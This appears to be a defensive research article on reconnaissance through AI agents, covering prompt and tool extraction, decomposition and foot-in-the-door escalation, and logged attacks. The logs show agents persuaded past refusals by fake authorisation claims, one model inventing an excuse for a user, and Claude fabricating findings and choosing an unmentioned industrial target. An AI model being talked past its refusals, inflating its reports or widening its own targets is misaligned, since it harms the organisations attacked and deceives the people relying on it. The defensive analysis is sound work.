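# Reconnaissance of AI agents through harmless-looking requests: how it works, why filters miss it and how to detect it

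## AI agents, reconnaissance and requests that prepare an attack

Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target in order to plan an attack on it. When the target is an AI agent, or something an AI agent can reach, an attacker can often get this information by asking the agent. A request for the path of a log file or the name of a server does little or no harm alone, and an agent may answer dozens like it on an ordinary day. The request is preparatory if the answer supplies something that a later attack needs, but its wording usually doesn't show this.

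### Agents, tool calls and sessions

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as having at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model its tools. Larger systems may include several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. The scaffolding passes a request to the model, which picks an action. The scaffolding then carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks another action or writes its answer. An agent can therefore inspect a live machine and report what it finds, whereas a chatbot without tools can disclose only what its training, its instructions and the conversation contain.

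A tool call is a single action that an agent takes through software outside the model, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, a tool server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The model chooses a tool to suit the user's request, the agent's software sends the call, and the server returns a result or an error. Errors should explain what went wrong so that the model can correct its inputs and try again, but an outsider can also learn something from them.

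A session is one continuous conversation or task, after which the agent normally starts afresh. Unless the operator has added some form of memory, the model cannot see on Tuesday what a user asked on Monday. The tools have even less information to connect one request with the next. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) describes how the July 2026 version of the protocol dropped sessions. The previous version required a handshake at the start of each connection and let developers decide whether to assign a session number. A server that now needs to tie one call to an earlier one, for example to keep a shopping basket, must issue an identifier, and the model must send it back with each later call. The protocol therefore provides no built-in way for a tool server to link five related requests to one person, and an operator who wants to link them has to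 use account records and logs.

Operators can place defences at different points around this loop. A per-request filter accepts or blocks each message without regard to earlier ones. It can sit between the user and the model, between the model and a tool, or on the outgoing answer. A monitor is a second system that reads the record of an agent's messages and tool calls and raises an alarm. It can finish its check after the agent replies. A stateful monitor keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge later ones.

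NIST divides protections into controls on the model, controls on the agent system and human oversight. It places continuous monitoring among the agent system controls, along with restrictions on data and tools. Human oversight mostly means approvals. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the software ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. Few operators would consider reading a version number sensitive, so confirmations probably stop very little reconnaissance. The protocol also recommends logging tool use for audit, which matters more here because monitoring relies on those logs.

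### Reconnaissance before and after entry

Computer security had a vocabulary for all this before agents existed. Much of it comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups attackers' specific actions, called techniques, under their goals, called tactics. Version 20, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks. Information-gathering falls mainly under two of the tactics, one covering the period before an attacker gets into the network and the other the period after.

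The tactic that ATT&CK calls Reconnaissance takes place before the attacker enters the target's systems. The attacker collects information that will help plan the operation, such as the names and software versions of the target's machines, the layout of its network, its suppliers, and the roles and email addresses of its staff. Some techniques involve contact with the target, such as scanning a block of its internet addresses or tricking an employee into disclosing information. Others rely only on outside sources, such as public code repositories, domain registries and commercial data sellers.

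Discovery happens after an attacker has gained access to a system and needs to learn about it. MITRE ATT&CK lists techniques for finding out which accounts exist, what the file system contains, which programs are running, which other machines are reachable and which security products are in use. Attackers often do this with the same built-in operating system tools that administrators use.

Security vendors have noted this overlap before. F5's *Overview of MITRE ATT&CK Tactic* observes that Discovery tends to look like normal administrative behaviour. Tripwire's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework* suggests that money spent on detecting Discovery will probably return less than money spent on almost any other tactic, because staff do many of the same things in their daily jobs. Neither vendor offers measurements, but their reasoning is plausible. Tripwire's advice to establish what normal activity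 looks like before hunting for the abnormal also applies to agents.

ATT&CK's line between Reconnaissance and Discovery is harder to apply to agents. Someone outside a network can ask an agent a question that it answers by running a diagnostic from inside. The asker has not broken in, but the answer is the kind of fact that ATT&CK files under Discovery. Partly for reasons like this, MITRE keeps a companion catalogue for AI systems, ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. Similarly, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents to NIST's request for advice widely agreed that established security practice still applies to agents but will need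 adapting.

ATLAS has an entry on how attackers learn an agent's configuration. MITRE D3FEND's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, which reproduces the entry in MITRE's catalogue of defences, lists three methods. An attacker can open the dashboard used to configure the agent, read its configuration files, or ask the agent which tools it has. Only the last method works with access to the chat window alone.

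### The agent as target and the agent as scout

An attacker may be targeting the agent itself and its host, the machine it runs on. It then helps them to know the agent's tools, permissions and limits, and the files and accounts around it. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Tool Definitions*, a list of the agent's tools shows an attacker which actions they could carry out through the agent, which external data stores it gives access to, and whether it can send data out, for example by email.

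OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the published threat model for a widely used open-source agent, lists no specific mitigation against a user who asks for the agent's tools, and rates the remaining risk as low. That rating seems fair for software whose documentation anyone can read, but not for an agent that a company has connected to its internal systems, because the list of tools would also reveal some of those systems.

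An attacker may instead use an agent to scout an organisation that has no connection to it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), a technique added in March 2026, covers the simplest version, in which attackers ask public AI services to pick out promising targets, work out who holds which job, or identify the technology a company uses. An agent with tools can do more than summarise public information. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents both as things to protect and as tools for security work, describes agents that break reconnaissance into subtasks and combine live data with what the model already knows. In a real attack in September 2025, the group that MITRE ATT&CK lists as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations.

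An operator whose own agent is the target knows what the agent can reach and can usually find out whether the person asking is an employee. When the target is a third party, the operator can see the conversation but knows little about the network being discussed or who has permission to test it. The third party is in an even worse position because, as MITRE ATT&CK notes, much of this activity takes place where it cannot see. Official guidance has also tended to treat the two cases separately. NIST told respondents that it did not want feedback on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, so the advice it collected mostly concerns agents as targets.

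### Mapping, assembling and moving by small steps

Whatever their target, attackers may send harmless-looking requests for different reasons. Some want to learn which tools the agent will use, for whom, and which requests it will refuse. Refusals are as useful to them as answers. *Causality Laundering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to read a file and is denied permission. The denial confirms that the file exists, because a missing file would have produced a different error. The attacker in that paper plants text in material the agent reads, such as an email, but a user who sees the error message can draw the same inference.

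Other attackers want to piece together information that the agent would not provide all at once. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) examines an attacker who has access only to the public interface and sees the agent's final answers, but not its instructions, tool choices or raw tool outputs. The attacker repeatedly sends ordinary task queries to try to reconstruct the knowledge behind one of the agent's tools. Splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless is called a decomposition attack. The complete harmful result may never appear in the conversation, because the attacker assembles it afterwards.

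The remaining aim is to move by small steps towards a request that the agent would have refused at the start. The idea comes from social psychology. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, called it the foot-in-the-door technique. According to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, they telephoned Californian households and asked some of them to answer a few questions about soap. Three days later, 52.8% of that group agreed to let five or six men spend two hours cataloguing their household products, compared with 22% of people who had received no earlier call. The effect in people has not replicated consistently. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the experiment and found the effect in Ukraine but not Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

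Language models also differ in how much earlier turns affect their answers. For *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) built 1,500 conversations that escalate from innocent questions to a harmful request, then sent that request to seven models with and without the lead-up. The lead-up raised compliance with requests about illegal activities by about 32 percentage points in two of OpenAI's older models, but made almost no difference in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. With requests for offensive content, it lowered compliance by about 8 points in OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11 in its GPT-5 Mini. All seven models are now old, and they were tested only on what they wrote, without tools. The results still show that earlier turns can change how some models, but not all, answer an identical request.

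Assembling facts and escalating by small steps both take several turns, but a defence that works against escalation can fail completely against assembly. Someone who escalates eventually sends a request that is objectionable on its face, so Kumarappan and Mujoo propose judging that final request again without the conversation. Someone assembling facts may never send such a request, and removing the conversation would then discard the only evidence.

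### Six questions to a help-desk agent

Suppose a company's help-desk agent can read logs and run read-only diagnostics, which report on a system without changing it. Over an afternoon, someone asks it for six facts about one of the company's services and about the agent itself. MITRE ATT&CK has a matching Discovery technique for each of the first five, but not for the sixth. An on-call engineer, who must respond when a service fails, has an ordinary reason to want all six.

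| Fact requested | Why an on-call engineer would ask | Discovery technique |
|---|---|---|
| Where the service keeps its logs | To find the error messages | Log Enumeration |
| Which account the service runs under | To see whether missing permissions caused the failure | System Owner/User Discovery |
| Which software version it uses | To check for a known bug or a missed update | Software Discovery |
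| Which hosts it talks to | To see whether the fault lies in another system it depends on | System Network Connections Discovery |
| Which addresses it can reach | To rule out a blocked connection | Remote System Discovery |
| What the agent must refuse | To know which repairs to do by hand | No direct match |

The engineer could ask all six questions in this order in one session and have the service running again soon afterwards. An intruder with the engineer's password could ask the same questions and get the same answers. The read-only restriction would remain in force but would not help, because it only prevents changes and the intruder has not asked for any.

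The first five requests gather facts about the service and its surroundings, while the question about refusals reveals the agent's limits. Escalation in small steps would show only in later requests, for instance if the same person went on to ask for a configuration file that the agent would have declined to open at the outset. Some of the hosts and addresses in the list may belong to a supplier or a customer, in which case the diagnostics for the company's service also reveal information about someone else's network.

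## Listing what an agent can reveal and what the pieces add up to

The operator of the help-desk agent could have predicted all six answers, since each was either in the agent's instructions or available through its tools. A defender's first job is to list, before anyone asks, what an agent can disclose. The list should cover the agent's instructions and limits, its tools and the inputs they accept, its data sources, the machines it can inspect, the network around them, and the controls that restrict or record what it does. For each item, the defender also needs to know what an attacker would gain from it and how it could leak.

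### How facts get out

The simplest way to learn what an agent can access is to ask it. For example, someone asks which databases the agent can search, and it lists them. Operators often want the agent to answer such questions, because people can't use a tool they don't know about.

A refusal reveals more if the agent explains it. Suppose the agent says it won't restart a billing database because only the finance team may request that. The asker now knows that the agent is connected to the database and which team to impersonate.

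An error message about a missing input usually names the input and may list the values it accepts, so a few failed calls can reveal how a tool works. When a program crashes, the message often contains a file path and a version number. An agent that reports only that the call failed reveals none of this, but an agent trying to be useful may repeat the whole message.

Tool output is easy to overlook because it may contain more than the user asked for. When an agent runs a status report to find a version number, the report may also give the service's account name and log location. If the agent pastes the report into its answer, the user learns three of the six facts from one question. An operator who builds the list from users' questions will miss these extras. Collecting sample outputs from every tool and marking each value in them takes longer but finds more.

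*ContextLeak* (2026) describes a route that, unlike those above, doesn't require the attacker to message the agent. The attacker publishes a tool on a public marketplace and words its name and description so that agents will choose it and pass it their working context as input. That context includes the names and descriptions of the other tools the user has installed. The attacker has to know which agent product the victim uses, but not which model runs it. Someone who reviews only the agent's answers would not see this leak, so the inventory should also record who wrote each tool.

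### MITRE ATLAS as a checklist

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) helps check whether the list is complete. The entry on agent configuration mentioned earlier, which is part of the Discovery tactic, now has four parts. Embedded Knowledge covers the data sources an agent can access, and Tool Definitions covers its tools. Activation Triggers are the keywords or events that start the agent. Call Chains, which MITRE added in March 2026, are paths by which text from a user or a model is run as code.

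A separate entry, Discover LLM System Information, covers the agent's instructions, the special characters that separate parts of its input, and the keywords that call its functions. It also covers the help-desk question about refusals, which had no direct match in ATT&CK. MITRE notes that attackers want the instructions partly to get around the agent's guardrails.

| What the agent can disclose | What an attacker gains | Likeliest routes | Closest ATLAS entries |
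|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and limits | Which requests will fail, and which exceptions the rules allow | Direct answer, explained refusal | Discover LLM System Information |
| Tools and their inputs | Which actions are possible through the agent | Direct answer, error message | Tool Definitions, Call Chains |
| Data sources | Where valuable records are, and where planted text would reach the agent | Direct answer, tool output | Embedded Knowledge, Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
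| Host facts (paths, accounts, versions) | Which known flaws apply, and what an intruder could control | Tool output, error message | Process Discovery |
| Network facts | Which systems an intruder could move to next | Tool output, error message | Cloud Service Discovery |
| Controls | Which actions need approval or leave a record | Explained refusal, error message | Cloud Service Discovery |

The six rows don't cover activation triggers, so an operator should add them. An attacker who knows that the agent starts when an email or a new support ticket arrives can start it without an account.

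ATLAS is weaker on the ordinary computer systems around an agent. Process Discovery mainly covers recognising AI software among a machine's running programs. Cloud Service Discovery covers the services an organisation rents, including its security and logging services, which is why it appears twice in the table. Neither covers where a service keeps its logs or which account it runs under. The ATT&CK techniques in the help-desk table are a better guide for those rows.

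Some relevant ATLAS entries are also outside Discovery, so anyone who reads only that category will miss them. MITRE lists extracting an agent's instructions under Exfiltration, stealing passwords and keys from its configuration under Credential Access, and Gather RAG-Indexed Targets under Reconnaissance. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and giving them to the model along with the question.

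MITRE also grades techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, but the grades are a poor guide to which rows to fill in first. MITRE grades extracting the instructions as only Feasible under Exfiltration, but grades a nearly identical entry under Discovery as Demonstrated.

### What public assistants say about themselves

In 2026, Akamai, which sells internet security services, measured how much public assistants disclose when simply asked. Its testers questioned chatbots on more than 170 hosts, all in the top 500,000 of a popularity ranking by Cisco. They chose assistants built by specialist vendors because they assumed these would be better protected than ones companies had built for themselves. Each question was short, generic and self-contained. The testers did not build up trust over several turns, plant instructions or try to extract real secrets.

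| Subject of the question | Success rate | Share of successful answers that said yes |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Does not apply |
| What it must refuse | 40% | Does not apply |
| Whether it can search documents or a knowledge base | 54% | 100% |
| Whether it takes in material automatically from ticketing or documentation systems | 56% of a subset | 37% |
| Whether it has access to private or confidential data | 73% of a subset | 0% |
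| Whether it can act through tools or connected systems | 45% | 24% |
| Which tools it has | 50% of a smaller subset | Does not apply |

A question succeeded here if the assistant answered it, whether or not the answer was sensitive, a distinction Akamai makes for the capability questions. Even a "no" counted, so the question about private data succeeded 73% of the time although no assistant said it had any. The question about knowledge bases succeeded 54% of the time, and every successful answer was a yes. The question about tools succeeded 45% of the time, but only about 11% of all replies confirmed that the assistant had tools. Many of these chatbots may not have had any, so the low figure does not show that assistants withhold this information.

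The 85% is the least worrying number in the table, because a shop's assistant is of little use to customers if it won't say what it can do. The answers about limits are more useful to an attacker because they often named categories such as internal systems or unauthorised actions. Akamai says such an answer can also reveal what an assistant can do but has been instructed not to.

The denials about private data may be less protective than they seem. In some of the cases that Akamai's staff reviewed by hand, the assistant could not have done the tasks it described without sensitive information. Someone who asked about both its tasks and its private data could infer that it had such information, despite its denial.

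Akamai calls its figures a lower bound because an attacker could use several turns, a plausible pretext and details from earlier answers. That is reasonable for how much these assistants would disclose to someone persistent, but the figures are not a lower bound on harm, because Akamai did not test whether the answers made any attack succeed. The company also sells a firewall for AI applications that is supposed to detect this kind of probing, and its write-up recommends such protection.

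### Extracting instructions and tool definitions

An agent's system prompt contains the standing instructions that its operator gives the model before the user's first message. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) explains that, under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software also adds the names and descriptions of the available tools to the system prompt. Anyone who obtains the full prompt therefore also gets a list of tools.

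For *Just Ask*, the widest recent test of extraction, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tries different ways of asking a model about its instructions and favours those that have worked. By their measure, it succeeded against all 41 commercial models they tried in January 2026. A single request was enough for 33 of them, and the other eight took a longer exchange. The agent needed 4.8 turns on average for models available only through their makers' services, compared with 1.3 for versions that hobbyists and other third parties had modified.

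Zheng and colleagues had no true copy of most of the prompts, so their 100% success rate counts an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar results. A model that describes the same generic safety rules each time would pass even if those rules didn't come from hidden instructions. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word. Another 29% recovered specific rules and priorities, and 68% yielded little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines.

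Their tests on finished products are more convincing. The real prompts for two coding assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, can be recovered from the published source code. The extracted versions scored 0.87 and 0.67 for similarity of meaning to the real prompts, where 1 is a perfect match. Anthropic's Claude Code disclosed its instructions in response to a plain request. Its sub-agents refused at first, but disclosed theirs when the researchers told the main agent to persuade them. The recovered text showed which sub-agent could only read files and what another must never do to a code repository. An operator with several agents should therefore test what they will disclose to each other as well as to users.

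In a controlled test on four models with known prompts, telling the model not to reveal its instructions helped very little, lowering the average similarity score from 0.72 to 0.68. A detailed description of extraction methods lowered it to 0.59. An operator should assume that a determined user can learn the gist of the system prompt, and should include the prompt's contents in the list of what the agent can reveal.

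An agent's system prompt is harder to extract when users can't see the agent's reasoning or tool calls. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an existing attack on 150 system prompts of increasing complexity. The simplest were about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) long and contained only a role for the model to play. The most complex came from real services, ran to 4,000 tokens or more, and included tool specifications, working procedures and safety rules. The attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured, and also when users could see only the final answer.

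Li and colleagues then designed a stronger attack and tried it on a chatbot and on six agents that operate phones, websites or computers through the screen. They also measured adversarial utility, or how much the recovered prompt raises the success rate of a later attack. Their method copied the prompts about 12% more faithfully than earlier methods on both the chatbot and the agents. The average gain in adversarial utility was 6.0% on the chatbot but 30.5% on the agents. A better copy of the instructions seems to help an attacker more when the target can act, probably because an agent's instructions describe the actions available.

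Li and colleagues also give an example of how checking for leaks by matching words can misjudge them. The original instruction told an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise coming events. A false copy, which said the agent must refuse to do this, scored 59 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase scored less than 3. Nearly all the extractions by Zheng and colleagues were paraphrases, so a filter that blocks answers containing the exact text of the prompt would have missed most of them.

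### Extracting the data behind an agent

Extracting the contents of an agent's data sources usually takes more questions than extracting its instructions. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* identifies two obstacles to reconstructing the records behind a particular tool. The agent may pick a different tool from the one the attacker wants, or it may shorten the question before passing it on. For example, a detailed description of symptoms can reach a medical database as the single word "headache", so the database returns the same general records again. The paper's attack is designed to overcome both obstacles, so they slow collection but don't prevent it.

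The outsider may also be another agent. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) had AI assistants negotiate with the agent of a travel, property or insurance company on behalf of 12 fictional users. The company's agent worked on the genuine task while also pursuing a hidden aim over several turns, and gave a plausible reason for each request. In 611 of the 864 attacks it tried to get private information, and in the other 253 it tried to bring about something the user had not wanted, such as a cancelled appointment or a more expensive purchase.

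On travel planning, the attacks on privacy succeeded 27.6% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88.5% against OpenAI's GPT-5, with five other models in between. For the models tested on all three subjects, the rates ranged from 37.9% to 84.7% and averaged 64%. Attacks meant to make the agent take unwanted actions succeeded 33% of the time. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but the pattern is not consistent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the travel task as GPT-5 but leaked in 56% of attacks.

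Information was more likely to leak if it was related to the task. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled insurance and property, details that the other side needed only in general terms leaked in full in 91% to 94% of attacks. Related details that the other side did not need leaked in 78% to 83%, and unrelated ones in 58% to 72%. This puts a help-desk agent at risk, because almost any fact about a server is relevant to some possible fault. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider whether each disclosure was necessary reduced its leakage on travel planning, but only from 67% to 44%.

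The users in ConVerse were invented, a language model simulated their files and tools, and the information at stake was personal. Its rates therefore can't be applied directly to file paths and host names, but they are consistent with Akamai's findings. In Akamai's study, a blunt question about private data got no admissions from public chatbots, while in ConVerse, requests tied to a shared task got private data from assistants more often than not. The two studies tested different systems, so the wording of the requests may not be the only reason for the difference.

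None of these studies measured how often agents disclose the host and network facts in the help-desk example. Operators will have to test their own agents by requesting each item on the list and recording what the agent reveals, including in refusals and error messages.

### Fifty-seven combinations

A finished inventory still lists each fact separately, but an attacker will use several together. A set of *n* facts has 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more (all possible subsets, minus the single facts and the empty set), so six facts have 57. A reviewer who approves the six help-desk answers one at a time has checked none of these combinations. If the operator then connects a tool that discloses a seventh fact, the number rises to 120. These counts show how many combinations the reviewer misses, and formal methods can measure how much a series of answers leaks.

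Nobody needs to examine every combination. The reviewer can start with the 15 pairs and ask of each whether the two facts together allow a step that neither allows alone. If so, the pair gets a mark, and every larger group that contains it is covered too. Groups of three need checking only if they contain no marked pair. For the help-desk agent, a reviewer might mark these:

| Marked pair | What the two facts show together |
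|---|---|
| Software version and service account | Whether a known flaw applies, and what an intruder who used it would control |
| Hosts the service talks to and addresses it can reach | Which connections are open but normally unused |
| Log location and the agent's refusals | Whether information that the agent withholds might also be in a file it will read |

These three marked pairs cover 37 of the 57 combinations. The reviewer can go through the remaining 20 (12 pairs and 8 groups of three) in a few minutes. Anyone who collects any four of the six facts will have at least one marked pair.

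Choosing which pairs to mark takes judgement, and another reviewer might add the software version paired with the reachable addresses. But marking too many would make the marks useless, because if all 15 pairs were marked, any two questions would complete one. Even with three marked, the on-call engineer who asks all six questions completes every marked pair, so a completed pair is only a reason to look more closely.

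In a case study in MITRE's catalogue, researchers combined findings in this way while testing Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared the agent's tools and found that shell commands could run in an isolated environment without access to secret keys, while the file-reading tool ran outside it. They also found that issues and comments posted on GitHub could start the agent. The difference between the tools showed them where a key might be exposed, and the triggers gave them a way to reach it. In their test setup, the agent disclosed the key.

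Facts that are already public should stay on the list, with a note of where they appear. MITRE recommends limiting what an organisation publishes about its agents' tools, triggers and data sources, but some facts will be public anyway. If the service's login page displays its version number, an attacker has half of the first marked pair before the conversation begins and can complete it with a single question about the account name.

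## What recorded attacks show about how work is split and explained

Investigators have now read thousands of requests that real attackers sent to AI agents, which show what facts attackers collect and how they persuade an agent to help. Many attackers divide the work into pieces that look routine, and many also tell the agent that someone has authorised it. In nearly all the published cases, the attacker used an agent to scout other organisations, so the lessons apply less directly to a help-desk agent that outsiders question about its own surroundings.

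### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the fullest account from an AI provider, attributes a campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of the targets.

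The human attackers chose the targets. Software they had built around Claude Code then divided each attack into small technical jobs for sub-agents, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. Each sub-agent received only its own job, which looked legitimate when judged alone. The software tracked progress across the whole attack, decided when to start the next phase and combined results from several sessions.

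Some of the jobs would have looked suspicious even after the work was split, so the operators claimed to work for real security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. This gave a reason for scanning a company's systems, and each job was so small that little in it could contradict the story.

During reconnaissance, the agent catalogued targets' systems, studied how users logged in and looked for weaknesses, often across several targets at once. Inside one network, it mapped internal services and address ranges and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. A defender would find most of these facts in the host and network rows of the inventory.

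Human operators approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of activity that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers disputed how autonomous the attack was. The percentage also doesn't measure how much of that work succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

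Anthropic gives few details of how it noticed the campaign. It says that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and that at its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. No person works that fast, so the pace was a strong sign of automation. That sign would be missing if someone asked a help-desk agent six questions over an afternoon.

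### The stories attackers tell

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of prompt logs that attackers had left behind. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store these logs on the user's machine, so the researchers could read the attackers' requests and often the agents' replies.

The researchers found no sophisticated tricks for getting past the models' safeguards. One of the most common methods was to claim to own the equipment, which many models accepted without proof. Other attackers said they were working on a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on targets built for the purpose. One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as a contest while seeking free access to live surveillance cameras. The agent made more than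 4,200 tool calls for this operator in two long sessions.

Another attacker wrote a general claim of authorisation into the agent's persistent memory, so that it applied to every later session. Operators who give an agent memory should therefore stop users from recording their own permissions in it.

Logs from other investigations show similar attacks. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) examines an attacker who took about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies. Business Standard's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* covers 28 chat sessions from the ransomware gang Aur0ra. Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026) also describes how the gang dealt with refusals. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*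 summarises an analysis by the malware research group OALABS.

| Attacker | Story told to the agent | What happened when the agent refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder in Mexican government systems | The work was part of a bug bounty | The agent gave in after the attacker kept changing the scenario |
| Aur0ra | The break-ins were a simulation or test | The gang got past almost every refusal |
| Amateur who breached at least 14 companies | The targets had authorised a test attack | The attacker got past the refusals, of which there were ten in over 1,000 sessions |

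The log contains ten refusals in more than 1,000 sessions, or about 1%, but it also includes harmless work. In one session, the attacker asked for help with his CV. Nobody has published how many sessions contained a request that the agent should have refused, so the refusal rate for such requests is unknown.

A model can also strengthen a weak story by itself. Cisco Talos describes an operator who was sending bulk email to lists of addresses, some apparently taken from other companies. The model at first objected that the recipients had never signed up, but dropped the objection when the operator said they were former users of his site. The lists in the project had other companies' names on them, which was evidence against his story, but the model suggested that the names were only internal labels, an excuse the operator had not offered.

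Models did not accept every explanation users gave. The model often demanded proof of permission when some inexperienced users asked for tests of a company's systems. But its response to the same user could vary between conversations. It declined to run an exploit against a live website for a Brazilian operator without written authorisation, yet in other conversations it helped the operator with password attacks after only a short claim of ownership. The operator had acknowledged that one address belonged to a shared hosting service, not the target, but password tests against that address followed later.

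These stories are hard to reject because honest users tell them too. Cisco Talos found one workspace built around a real bug bounty that listed which systems the researcher could and could not test. The researcher produced more than 40 findings with the model's help, and Cisco Talos judged the work legitimate. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos says that models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who look for flaws for a living.

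### How attackers divide the work

Some attackers in the Talos logs split risky work across several sessions and files, building one component at a time. Axios reports that some started a new session partway through a task to get around restrictions, which also hid the earlier steps from the model.

A set of attack tools called Hephaestus went further by dividing the work among different agents. According to Cisco Talos, it had more than a dozen agents with narrow roles and 15 written procedures, each covering one stage of an attack. No agent had the full objective, and the instructions reportedly used neutral language. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected. The operators may not have needed a cover story, since no single agent received much that would look suspicious.

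An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 used a similar arrangement. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes up to eight sub-agents working in parallel, each with its own target or technique. The security firm Dream, which investigated the attack, reports that the sub-agents mapped 21 connected government systems in about four days.

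A model that refuses only the last request in a series may refuse too late. One person in the Talos logs asked for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's protection. After some questions to the user, the model built it. When the user later asked for help with faults, the requests revealed that they controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model refused from then on, but the user already had the basic tool. Reconnaissance has the same problem, because an agent that starts refusing at the sixth question has already answered the first five.

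The Mexican logs show how requests can progress from gathering information to seeking access. Oasis Security's examples start with the layout of internal systems, move on to the network, its services and possible ways in, and then turn to collecting credentials and moving between machines. An administrator might send the early requests, but the later ones are much harder to explain as maintenance.

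A user's requests may also not reveal the eventual target, because the agent can find one that the user never mentioned. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines an intrusion at a Mexican water utility during the same campaign. The attacker asked Claude to explore the company's office network, and it found a server that connected the network to industrial equipment. Claude identified the server as important without being told about such systems, researched how to get in, and tried an automated password attack, which failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had planned to target industrial equipment, so to spot the new target, a monitor would have had to read the agent's findings and tool calls as well as the user's messages.

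### Patterns across 832 banned accounts

Single cases can't show which behaviour is common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the actions in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

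The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, but the mix changed. Observations of Account Discovery (finding out which accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% from the first half to the second, while observations of attackers developing their own tools fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift from preparing attacks towards working inside networks. The rise is modest, though, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the growth in high-risk cases over the same period. Better detection could also have affected the count of Account Discovery.

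The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic's risk score rates from 0 to 100 how concerning an account's misuse is, and its correlation with the number of techniques was only 0.27. The number of techniques therefore accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 received the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

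The kind of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others in the same network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score mainly to how it chained its techniques. A defender who only counts different types of request would miss this, because a short sequence in which each request uses the previous answer can be more dangerous than a long list of unrelated questions.

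But the study included only accounts that had already been banned. The weak correlation shows that breadth is a poor predictor of Anthropic's score among known offenders. Without ordinary users for comparison, the study can't show whether breadth helps to tell an attacker from an on-call engineer. Breadth may also have helped Anthropic find some of these accounts, in which case the study would understate breadth's value for detection.

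### Reconnaissance in the 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes later groups that turned reconnaissance into a continuous process. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had a lead agent divide the work among many sub-agents, which searched for systems exposed to the internet, identified their software and checked it against known flaws. The findings went into a memory that lasted between sessions, and each round added targets for the next.

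Other groups used agents to prepare more ordinary attacks. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It also gathered public information to build lists of people to target with fraudulent emails.

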